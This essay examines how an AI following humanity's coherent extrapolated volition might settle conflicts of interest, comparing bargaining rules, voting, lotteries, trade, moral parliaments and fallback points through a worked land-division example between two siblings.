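A year later, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) named this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It resembles convergentism but covers people's values and plans as well as their moral beliefs. Leibo and colleagues compare it with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace that axiom and still have a consistent geometry, and the researchers think one can similarly plan for safe AI without assuming that people will agree.

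They propose managing conflict instead. In their view, societies hold together because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, not because people share the same values. They would let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, and divide authority over those systems among users, developers, companies and regulators. They also stress in the 2024 paper that any decision about a shared AI system will have losers, who need reasons to remain part of society. Similarly, in a family, Ada still has to be willing to live next door to Ben if he gets the strip.

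Most of Leibo and colleagues' examples concern culture. Christians believe in an individual soul, which Buddhists deny. Some societies think fairness means equal shares, while others reward effort, give according to need or respect rank. The researchers also mention "genuinely divergent interests", but they say much less about people who share a culture and want the same thing. Francis and Charles were both Catholic rulers who thought that a king should enlarge his territory, but they fought over Milan because only one of them could rule it. A Christian and a Buddhist, by contrast, can live peacefully as neighbours without agreeing about the soul. So conflicts of interest may be better evidence that conflict will persist than many of the researchers' examples.

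Culture can still help people settle a conflict of interest. Leibo and colleagues imagine two people dividing a cake. Depending on the context, it might feel appropriate to cut it down the middle, to let one person cut and the other choose, or to give less to whoever is on a diet. If everyone around the lake followed a custom that the elder child chooses first, Ada and Ben might accept it, even though both would still want the strip.

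The objection goes too far as a criticism of Yudkowsky. He says that the AI might find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent, and that the programmers must not force it to find an answer. He has also explained that "coherent" means only that the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, even if other parts conflict.

Leibo and colleagues also misread one of Yudkowsky's stories. In it, al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. They can't expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice he would accept, and then follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would recommend extrapolating the wishes of everyone in the world. Leibo and colleagues take this to mean that the two sides discover that they share a single set of extrapolated wishes. But the programmers agree to the method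 because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam, which Yudkowsky doesn't expect.

Arbital gives a similar example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments are a good way to find out. The page notes that such agreement is easier before anyone knows the answer. This is a serious limitation for Ada and Ben, who can already tell which of them most rules would favour.

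### Choosing a fairer procedure

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking people which procedure they want. He doesn't intend it to be permanent, and people might replace it with a legislature, a constitution or another kind of AI. In the same paper, he gives lower priority to his own rules about how much agreement the AI needs. He worries that they would make a bad procedure too hard to replace, because people who wanted to stop compromising would first have to compromise on how to do so.

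CEV therefore need not leave the strip to whoever grabs it first. People who disagree about who should get a particular thing may still agree on a rule for deciding, especially if the rule covers many disputes. Suppose Ada and Ben expect to find many more strips of shore. Half of the strips will be worth 3 to Ada and 1 to Ben, and the other half the reverse. If they toss a coin for each strip, each gets an average of 1 per strip. If they always give the strip to whoever values it more, each gets an average of 1.5. Both would choose the second rule, provided they could trust each other to report honestly how much they valued each strip.

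But if there is only one strip and they know that Ben values it more, the second rule gives Ada nothing. She would prefer to toss a coin, and Ben wouldn't. They now disagree about the rule instead of the strip, so the AI still has no coherent wish to act on.

People could also use their freedom to replace CEV with something worse, and the selfish 80% might do so. Yudkowsky guesses that people would instead choose a successor with a built-in bill of rights, but he leaves the choice to them.

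The programmers must first choose whose wishes count, and for how much. Arbital gives every living person equal weight, partly because this is a simple rule that includes everyone who could object now. The commenter on the page replies that people could argue for many other rules, including ones that favour themselves without naming them. A rich woman might want to weight people by their current influence, and a woman with many children might want to include future generations.

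## Rules for dividing what several people want

If Ada and Ben still want the same land after reflection, they need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's wishes into one decision. Economists and philosophers have proposed many such rules, which give different answers even in simple cases.

### One plot, three answers

Suppose Ada and Ben have to divide a uniform plot of land of size 1. Ada gets a share *x*, which is worth *x* to her. Ben gets the rest, which is worth √(1 − *x*) to him. If they can't agree, both get 0. The whole plot is worth 1 to each of them, but half of it is worth 0.5 to Ada and about 0.71 to Ben, who needs room for a house more than for a garden.

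These numbers describe how each of them feels about gambles. Ben would be equally happy with half the plot or a 71% chance of getting all of it. For Ada, that chance is 50%.

One rule is to choose the division with the largest sum of their values, *x* + √(1 − *x*). Moving a little land from Ben to Ada raises her value at a rate of 1 and lowers his at a rate of 1/(2√(1 − *x*)). The sum is largest when these rates are equal, at √(1 − *x*) = 1/2, so Ben gets a quarter of the plot and Ada gets three quarters.

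John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, chose the division with the largest product of the two people's gains over no deal. Here the product is *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest when its square, *x*²(1 − *x*), is largest. Setting the derivative of the square to zero gives 2*x* − 3*x*² = 0, whose positive solution is *x* = 2/3, so Ada gets about 0.667.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that gives each person the same fraction of the best outcome they could get. Ada's and Ben's best outcomes are both worth 1, so *x* = √(1 − *x*). Then *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0, and Ada gets 0.618.

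| Rule | Ada's share | Value to Ada | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

All three rules give Ada more than half, although she and Ben have equal claims. If Ben valued land as she does, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would both split the plot equally. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that a person does better under both rules when the other party is more averse to risk. This makes sense as a prediction of how people bargain, because a cautious bargainer has more to fear from the talks breaking down. It is much less appealing as a standard of fairness, because it is hard to see why Ben should get less land for disliking gambles.

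Ben could also gain by lying about his tastes. If he persuades Ada that land is worth 1 − *x* to him, Nash's rule gives him half the plot instead of a third. Kıbrıs shows that under Nash's rule each person does best by appearing as unafraid of risk as possible, whatever the other does. If there is only one good to divide, each then gets half. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each person fully knows the other's tastes. Idealised reflection would supply that knowledge, but real siblings would have to guess.

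### What each rule assumes

One can also choose between the rules by the general conditions they satisfy. The table includes a fourth rule, equal gains, which gives everyone the largest possible equal gain over no deal. On Ada and Ben's plot, it also gives Ada 0.618.

| Condition | Largest sum | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other deal is better for someone and worse for nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
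| People in the same position get the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the units of one person's numbers changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing options that nobody was going to choose changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New options never hurt a person if everyone's best outcome stays the same | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies the first four conditions. Suppose we change Ada's and Ben's units so that his rule gives each of them exactly 1. No available deal can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and Nash's would give a larger product. Now add extra deals to make the set symmetrical, with none adding up to more than 2. Ada and Ben are in the same position and nothing should go to waste, so any rule that satisfies the four conditions must give each of them 1. Taking the extra deals away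 removes only options that nobody chose, so each still gets 1.

Only Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule satisfies the first three conditions and a slightly stronger version of the last. The two rules therefore differ in how much weight they give to the options people don't choose.

Suppose the council decides that Ada may own no more than two thirds of the plot, because she has other land nearby. Nash's rule still gives her two thirds, which is now the most she could get under any deal, while Ben gets only 58% of his best outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lowers her share to 48%, so that each gets 72% of their best outcome. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) criticises Nash's condition more generally for keeping the outcome fixed even when losing options greatly changes people's bargaining power.

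Nash defended the condition by arguing that if two people would consider a deal fair when they could choose anything, they should be willing to rule out some of the other deals in advance. His argument seems right about fairness, because Ada would not get more than two thirds under his rule even without the council's limit. But the limit might well weaken her position in an actual negotiation.

Nash's rule can leave someone worse off when a new option appears. Suppose Ada and Ben have a plan worth 0.75 to each of them, and giving everything to one of them would be worth 1 to that person and 0 to the other. A surveyor then finds a plan worth 1 to Ada and 0.7 to Ben. The product of their values rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so Nash's rule picks the new plan, and Ben drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would have them draw lots, with a 77% chance of the new plan and a 23% chance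 that Ben gets everything. Each then gets 0.77 on average, slightly more than before.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Now suppose Ben doubles the numbers he uses to report his values, so that his share is worth 2√(1 − *x*). He would still make the same choices and accept the same gambles.

The division with the largest sum now gives Ben the whole plot and Ada nothing, because moving land from Ada to Ben raises his value at a rate of 1/√(1 − *x*), which is never less than 1. Nash's product doubles for every division, so it is still largest when Ada has 0.667. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Ben's best outcome also doubles, so the fractions stay the same and Ada still gets 0.618.

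The change of scale has the opposite effect on the division under equal gains. Ada's share must now satisfy *x* = 2√(1 − *x*), which gives her 0.83. If Ben's larger numbers mean that he enjoys land more, adding up values favours him because he gets more enjoyment from the same land, while equalising gains favours Ada because Ben needs less land to be as well off as she is.

We can't tell from people's choices and gambles whether Ben's scale should have larger numbers than Ada's. Nash pointed out that even after we set the value of no deal at 0, we can multiply all of one person's numbers by any positive amount and still describe the same preferences. Adding Ada's numbers to Ben's is therefore like adding a length in metres to one in feet.

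Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks economists have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. If he can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert, he will try to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, and he may well judge correctly. He thinks we can make such comparisons for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, although we sometimes get them wrong. He is less confident about people who claim to love a very obscure kind of abstract art, because an outsider may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it.

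Harsanyi also distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Adding up values requires comparing gains, such as how much the strip would improve Ada's life and how much it would improve Ben's. Helping the worst-off person requires comparing levels, to find out whose life is going worse. Idealised reflection could make both comparisons more accurate, if there are facts about them to discover.

Using only people's rankings of the options, and ignoring how strongly they feel, might avoid the problem, but it severely limits which rules are possible. Kıbrıs reports that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that when two people bargain over a continuous range of options, any such rule must either let one of them dictate the outcome or always leave them without a deal.

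### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for adding up values rests partly on Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which has three assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the theorem with very little mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

1. We can give each outcome a number for each person, such that one gamble is better for that person than another exactly when its average number is higher.
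2. We can do the same for how good outcomes are morally.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

The theorem concludes that we can calculate the moral value of an outcome as

*w*<sub>A</sub> × (value to Ada) + *w*<sub>B</sub> × (value to Ben),

where *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are fixed positive weights.

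To see where the addition comes from, compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ada an orchard and Ben a house, and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Ada the orchard and Ben nothing, and tails gives Ben the house and Ada nothing. Each of them has an even chance of getting what they want in both cases, so by the third assumption the two tosses are equally good. Let *W* stand for moral value, with 0 for the outcome in which both get nothing. By the second assumption,

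½*W*(orchard and house) = ½*W*(orchard only) + ½*W*(house only).

The value of both together is the sum of their separate values. When an outcome affects only Ada, its moral value must follow its value to her, so her number has a fixed weight.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Ben's scale and halving his weight changes nothing, but someone still has to decide what his original weight was. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if we can compare people's well-being, and it doesn't matter morally who has which level of it, everyone's numbers must go on the same scale. This is a reasonable requirement, but meeting it requires the comparisons of well-being that made the problem hard.

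Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in the theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose one outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other 0. If the theorem's numbers equal well-being, the outcomes are equally good. If they are the square roots of well-being, the equal outcome totals about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen, but add that the theorem still ties our attitude to inequality to our attitude to risk. The theorem implies that someone who would turn down a double-or-nothing bet on their own well-being should also give priority to people who are worse off.

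The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes. It argues that we should trust the simple axioms more than a feeling that the AI should also value equality. That argument needs more support, because some people reject the axioms for the sake of fairness. If Ada and Ben have equally strong claims to one ring, adding up their utilities gives the same score to tossing a coin for it and to handing it to Ada. The economist Peter Diamond thought the coin toss was better, so in 1967 he rejected the second assumption.

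### Why voting cannot divide a cake

Voting doesn't require anyone to provide numbers, but Ada and Ben would each vote for themselves and tie. Adding a third claimant, their cousin Cleo, breaks the tie but creates a different problem. Suppose the three of them vote on three ways to divide the plot.

| Division | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

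Ben and Cleo both get more from Q than from P, so Q beats P by two votes to one. Ada and Cleo both get more from R than from Q, so R beats Q. Ada and Ben both get more from P than from R, so P beats R, and each option loses to one of the others.

Adding more options doesn't help. Whatever the division, two of them can take what the third has and share it. Even an equal split loses to one that gives Ada and Ben half each. If the family holds just two votes, whoever sets the order decides the result. Starting with P against Q leads to R, starting with Q against R leads to P, and starting with P against R leads to Q.

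Reflection wouldn't stop this, because all three are already voting intelligently for what they want. Voting works much better when people differ about something other than who gets what. If ten neighbours vote on a speed limit for boats, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their own favourite, some limit near the middle will beat or tie with every other. Votes also don't measure how much people care. Forethought warns that a majority could ban something it barely minds but a minority values highly.

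### Lotteries, turns and envy-free shares

Suppose the last strip of shore, still worth 1 to Ada and 3 to Ben, is too narrow to divide. Each rule can instead assign them chances of getting it.

| Rule | Ada's chance | Average value to Ada | Average value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Equal gains | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

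Nash mentioned that a fair bargain might use chance to decide who gains, like the helper's coin toss over the juice. Lotteries suit goods that people cannot usefully divide, such as a ring, a job or a single dose of medicine. They are wasteful when people would be happier with part of the good than with a chance at all of it. If Ada and Ben tossed a coin for the whole plot of size 1, the toss would be worth 0.5 on average to each of them. Splitting the plot in half would still give Ada 0.5, but it would give Ben 0.71.

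Taking turns suits goods that one person can use without spoiling them for the next. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives an example in which two people could each spend Sunday afternoon on their own project, but would achieve much more by working together. Suppose working alone is worth 2 to each person, while working together is worth 5 to the person whose project it is and 1 to the helper. Neither would agree to help just once, but if they alternate, each gets an average of 3. If they had only one Sunday, they could toss a coin to choose the project, and each would again expect 3.

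A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. Each person judges the shares only by their own tastes, so the test requires no comparison between people. On the plot where every square metre is alike, only equal halves are envy-free, since both people would prefer the larger share. None of the rules in the first table gives equal halves.

When parts of the land differ, one person can cut and the other can choose. On Ada and Ben's original plot, the whole slope was worth 15,000 points to Ada and the whole shore 5,000, and Ben's values were the reverse. Suppose Ada cuts and knows nothing about Ben's tastes, so she makes two shares worth 10,000 points each to her. One is two thirds of the slope, and the other is the rest of the slope and all the shore. Ben takes the second and gets about 16,700 points, while Ada gets 10,000.

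If Ada knows Ben's tastes, the advantage switches to her. She can offer him just over two thirds of the shore, which is worth slightly more than half the total to him, and keep a share worth nearly 16,700 points to her. Neither division leaves anyone envious. But fully informed siblings would both want to cut, so they might need to toss a coin to decide who does.

### Trade

If the strip's values are in thousands of pounds, Ben can take the strip and pay Ada £1,500, which leaves each of them £1,500 better off. A coin toss would give Ada only £500 on average. When an extra pound is worth about the same to people however much money they have, Nash's rule always gives them equal profits in this way.

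Trade depends on people valuing things differently. Suppose Ada values a square metre of slope *r* times as much as a square metre of shore, and Ben values shore *r* times as much as slope. If each starts with half the slope and half the shore, and they swap so that Ada has all the slope and Ben has all the shore, the value of each person's share rises by a fraction (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). The gain is 50% when *r* is 3, 20% when *r* is 1.5, and zero when *r* is 1.

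Nash gave an example in which Bill and Jack can swap possessions but have no money. Bill gets Jack's pen, toy and knife, and gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. The trade includes the ball even though Bill values it at 2 and Jack at only 1. Without the ball, Bill would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, for a product of 56. With it, they gain 12 and 5, for a product of 60. Under Nash's rule, the ball therefore serves as compensation to Jack, although including it reduces the total gain by 1.

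People can also trade because their moral views differ, and Ord calls this moral trade. For example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal improves the world.

Even opponents can trade if they agree about something else. Ord imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the two donations would cancel out, both would prefer to give the money to Oxfam. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then value the two political donations together at $500 for her side, and she should still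 give that up for $2,000 to Oxfam if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her own campaign.

A website called Repledge planned to arrange swaps like this for political donors before the 2012 US presidential election, but closed before arranging any, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. Trust is another obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul will keep his promise when she isn't there, and that he wasn't already planning to give up meat.

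Forethought expects trade to be very valuable in a rich future. For instance, people with ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way, while people who want as much happiness as possible take every other galaxy we can reach. Groups could also trade because they differ in which places they prefer, how they feel about risk, or how willing they are to wait. Groups with unlimited and very specific wants, like Annie and Bob with their different gods, have less to trade. Forethought adds that people with unlimited wants may settle for less if they bargain while they still lack ordinary comforts.

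Trade also does not determine how Ada and Ben split the gain. If Ada already owns the strip, and it is worth £1,000 to her and £3,000 to Ben, any price between those amounts is better for both of them than no sale. They agree that he should have it, but their interests now conflict over the price.

### The moral parliament

Voting and trade can also be combined. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed the parliamentary model for a person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote. In Bostrom's example, someone who gives 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism might donate some money to reducing existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

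If the largest party always won, the egoist delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option with 10% of the votes had a 10% chance of winning. The parliament in fact always takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

The same scheme could represent people instead of theories. Suppose the families around the lake have ten questions to decide, and a minority with 10% of the delegates disagrees with the majority on all of them. Both sides value winning each of nine questions at 1, but the minority values winning the remaining one at 50, while the majority values it at 0.5.

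| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each side votes for what it wants on every question | 5.9 | 8.55 |
| The minority wins its main question and gives up the rest | 50 | 9 |

Both sides prefer the deal. But if the largest group won every vote, real families would soon notice and the majority would stop bargaining, so they would have to use actual lotteries. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* recommends a version in which each option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes. It also treats the parliament as a general framework in which different procedures correspond to different ways of handling moral uncertainty, so the basic idea leaves a lot to decide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make it more definite by treating the theories as parties to a bargain.

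If Ada and Ben have half the delegates each and are voting only on how to divide a plot of size 1, each side votes to take the whole plot and has an even chance of winning. Both would prefer any division that gives Ada between 0.5 and 0.75 to this lottery. Nash's rule would give Ada 0.63 instead of 0.667, because their fallback is now the lottery rather than getting nothing. So the parliament helps them avoid a wasteful gamble, but they still need a bargaining rule to choose a division.

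### When each person wants only to be ahead

All these rules work less well for the larger part of the plot. Suppose again that Ada and Ben each care only about their lead over the other, and that they are level without a deal.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest sum | Every division scores 0. If Ben's scale doubles, he gets all the land |
| Nash | Equal halves, but Nash excluded cases in which the two cannot both gain |
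| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No answer, because each person's best possible gain is 0 and the fractions are 0/0 |
| Equal gains | Equal halves, with a gain of 0 for each |
| Majority vote | A tie between two people and a cycle among three |
| Lottery | One of them comes out ahead, but each expects an average lead of 0 |
| Taking turns | Each has the larger part half the time, for an average lead of 0 |
| Envy-free division | Equal halves |
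| Trade | No deal, because they have nothing to exchange |
| Moral parliament | An even chance for each, with nothing to bargain over |

Several rules give Ada and Ben equal halves of the land, but they would be just as happy if neither had any. A lottery or a rota might appeal to someone who enjoys being ahead more than they dislike being behind, but such a person no longer sees the situation as zero-sum.

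If each also cares about having land, and counts the other's holding against their own with the earlier weight *k*, both prefer a deal to nothing exactly when it gives Ada between *k*/(1 + *k*) and 1/(1 + *k*) of the land. This range covers every division in which both get something when *k* is 0, runs from a third to two thirds when *k* is 1/2, and shrinks to an equal split as *k* approaches 1. Nash's rule gives equal halves throughout, but both gain less as they care more about being ahead.

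### Choosing a rule

Before choosing a rule, it helps to know what sort of trouble to look for.

| Rule | What speaks for it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | It gives goods to whoever benefits most | The result depends on a guess about who feels more, or one person gets nothing |
| Nash | It needs no comparison of feelings and wastes nothing | A cautious person gets less, or loses when a new option appears |
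| Kalai–Smorodinsky | It needs no comparison of feelings, and shared opportunities don't hurt anyone | People argue over hopes that nobody expects to fulfil |
| Equal gains | It benefits everyone equally | Someone who is hard to please takes nearly everything |
| Majority vote | It is simple and familiar | People fight over the order of the votes |
| Lottery | It gives equal claims equal chances | Both would have preferred a share |
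| Taking turns | It lets everyone have the good for a while | Someone uses their turn to do something irreversible |
| Envy-free division | People judge shares by their own tastes | Everyone wants to be the one who cuts |
| Trade | Everyone involved prefers the result | They can't agree on a price, or have nothing to swap |
| Moral parliament | Small groups can win what matters most to them | Groups exaggerate how much they care |

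Ada and Ben could agree with every entry in this table and still choose differently. On the plot of size 1, Ada does best under the largest sum, which gives her 0.75, while Ben does best under an envy-free division, which gives him half. She can cite Harsanyi's theorem, and he can argue that neither of them should get less land because of their tastes. Both arguments are respectable, and neither sibling has to make a factual or logical mistake to prefer the rule that benefits them more.

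People could try bargaining over which rule to use. Eric van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) studies a procedure in which each of two people names a rule. If they can't both get what their own rules would give them, the procedure removes every outcome that gives either person more than that, and applies the two rules again to the remaining outcomes.

Suppose Ada names Nash's rule, which gives her 0.667, and Ben names Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which gives him 0.618. They can't both get these amounts, so the procedure removes every outcome that gives Ada more than 0.667 or Ben more than 0.618, and applies the rules again. Nash's rule still gives Ada 0.667, because removing options it wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its result. But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives Ben only 0.597, because his best possible outcome has fallen from 1 to 0.618, while Ada's has fallen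 only to 0.667. His share under that rule falls further each round, until Ada gets her 0.667. Ben would have done just as well by naming Nash's rule at the start.

Van Damme proved that Nash's rule is the only one in a large class that is always an equilibrium, meaning that if both people name it, neither can do better by naming another. Trockel reached a similar result in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002), using a procedure that allows any rule and any number of people. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that van Damme's procedure can waste possible gains, and modified it so that it leads to the same conclusions with fewer drawbacks.

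These results make Nash's rule a natural choice for people who have already accepted such a procedure. But Ben can work out in advance that van Damme's procedure will leave him with a third of the plot. He might reasonably suggest halving the land instead, and Ada might just as reasonably refuse.

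## Fallback points, spite and threats

If Ada and Ben never agree on a rule, what each of them gets is their fallback point. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both measure gains from this point, so changing it can change the result even if what Ada and Ben want stays the same. Social contract theories also depend on a fallback point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they describe a "no agreement position", often called the "state of nature".

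### What Ada and Ben get if they don't agree

On the plot of size 1, where a share *x* is worth *x* to Ada and leaves Ben with √(1 − *x*), Nash's rule gave Ada 0.667 because both got nothing without a deal. In the moral parliament, their fallback was in effect a coin toss for the whole plot, worth 0.5 on average to each, and her share fell slightly. Nash's rule then picks the division with the largest value of

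(*x* − 0.5)(√(1 − *x*) − 0.5).

If *s* = √(1 − *x*), then *x* = 1 − *s*² and the product becomes (0.5 − *s*²)(*s* − 0.5). Setting its derivative to zero gives 3*s*² − *s* − 0.5 = 0. The positive solution is about 0.608, so Ada gets about 0.631.

Other fallbacks change her share much more. In the last row, I assume Ben is stronger and that a fight would be worth 0.2 to Ada and 0.6 to him, once the damage is counted.

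| If they don't agree | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben | Ada's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets any land | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| They toss a coin for all of it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.631 |
| Each gets half | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| Each keeps what they have, and Ben has fenced off three quarters | 0.25 | 0.866 | 0.250 |
| They fight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.432 |

If each gets half or keeps what they have, there is nothing left to bargain over. All the land is already in use, so one of them could gain only if the other lost. The fallback has settled the dispute. (On the original plot, they could still both gain by swapping slope for shore.)

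Each fallback has an argument in its favour. Present holdings are realistic because people seldom give up what they already hold, but using them rewards Ben for fencing early. Equal shares suit heirs with equal claims, but are harder to defend if one of the people sharing the good made it. A coin toss also works for indivisible goods. With more than two people, the equivalent is to let someone chosen at random decide everything, which economists call a random dictator. The fallback in the last row has no moral appeal, but some theorists think any agreement has to start from there.

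### Should gains from force count?

In *Constitutional Contract* (1975), the economist James Buchanan imagines two people on an island without laws. One spends six units of effort and gets ten bananas, and the other spends five and gets twelve. Each then notices he could raid the other's store. They put more and more effort into raiding and guarding until neither can do better by changing what he does. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", and thinks people have no basis for making contracts until they reach it.

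Their first contract will probably be to disarm, because both are wasting effort that could go into picking bananas. But if one of them lives better by raiding than he would by his own work, he won't agree that each should keep the bananas he picks. If he is much stronger, they may even agree on slavery, with the weaker man working in return for slightly more than bare subsistence.

Meadowcroft (2023) explains in *Exchanges with and without the sword* that Buchanan was describing how institutions could arise among unequal people, not recommending slavery, which he thought plainly unfair. But Buchanan also wanted reforms to start from existing rights and to have the consent of everyone who holds them, because "there is no other place from which to start". Meadowcroft objects that this would give slaveowners a veto over abolition.

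In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects Buchanan's starting point and argues that a fallback must not include anything a person gained by making others worse off. He calls this rule the proviso, and bases it on John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Ben makes Ada worse off if her situation is worse than she could have expected if he hadn't been there. By this test, he makes her worse off if he steals her apples, but if he declines to help with the harvest, he only fails to make her better off, which the proviso allows.

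Gauthier's argument is partly about whether agreements last. If someone seizes what I have produced and then offers me a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply", as the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes him. Slaves would leave if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. So a master can't disarm without losing his slaves, and the agreement doesn't bring the saving on guards that was supposed to justify it.

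In 1988 Buchanan replied to Gauthier that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that the slave has none. Even if the master had captured him, Buchanan argued, an independent life was a "fantasy" as long as the master was around. Gauthier compares the slave's life with what it would be if the master were absent, whereas Buchanan assumes that the master is present and free to attack. Buchanan's comparison is the better guide to what a frightened person will sign, but it is a poor test of coercion, since the master is the reason the slave has no alternative.

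There is also a practical reason to side with Gauthier. If Ben and Ada know that the bargain will start from whatever each of them holds on Monday, each has a reason to move their fence on Sunday night. Refusing to count land gained this way removes that reason.

Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, objects that under the proviso Gauthier's bargainers arrive with rights to their talents and to what they produce, although nobody has agreed to those rights. Gauthier does this deliberately, because he thinks rights have to come before agreement. Rawls, by contrast, saw no sense in asking what each person would have produced outside society. Someone who shares Rawls's doubts will think Gauthier has settled much of the argument before the bargaining starts.

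The proviso also gives little guidance on Ada and Ben's land, which neither of them made. Each would have the whole plot if the other didn't exist, but they can't both start with all of it. Gauthier lets people take land for themselves if this leaves others at least as well off as when everyone used it in common, but many boundaries might pass that test.

### When a few people want to hurt the rest

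In the cases so far, nobody wants anyone else to suffer, but some real people do. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments, including "money burning" games, in which people make others worse off even when they lose out themselves.

Spite is a particular problem for the moral parliament, because its delegates expect something like a randomly chosen dictator if they fail to agree. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg supposes that an AI uses such a parliament to combine everyone's extrapolated wishes, and that a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment.

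The heretics' delegates must treat this punishment as a real possibility, even if its chance is very small. The fanatics offer to give it up if nearly everyone votes for a lesser punishment. The heretics accept, because they prefer the certainty of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment could still be horrifying, since it only has to be much milder than the worst thing a very clever AI could devise. The parliament doesn't choose at random, but the heretics' delegates bargain as if it did, so this doesn't help the heretics.

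Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, with simpler numbers. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while each of the other 99% would create a world worth +1 to everyone. With a random dictator, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

For ordinary people, the random draw is worse than a future in which the 1% take everything and leave everyone else unharmed, which has a value of 0. They would therefore give the 1% the entire future to avoid the draw. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use a random dictator as the fallback, and that anyone who can't reliably see this isn't smart enough to build CEV, "potentially including Eliezer".

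More generally, let *p* be the spiteful share of the population and *h* the harm that a spiteful dictator would do to each ordinary person. An ordinary person's expected value is (1 − *p*) − *ph*, which is negative exactly when

*ph* > 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 1%, *h* must be more than 99. If only one person in a million is spiteful, *h* must be nearly a million, which a superintelligent AI may be able to achieve. The condition can also hold in a small group. A reader of Cederborg's post gave an example with cake, spanking and five people, one of them a sadist. If the cake is worth 1 to each of the others and a spanking is worth −5, each of them can expect 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so they would give the sadist all the cake to be left alone.

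Spiteful people can also do well without meeting this condition. If 1% of people would leave everyone else with −50, an ordinary person can expect 0.49 and would accept losing up to about half the value of the future. If that 1% were merely selfish and would leave everyone else with 0, an ordinary person could expect 0.99 and would give up hardly anything.

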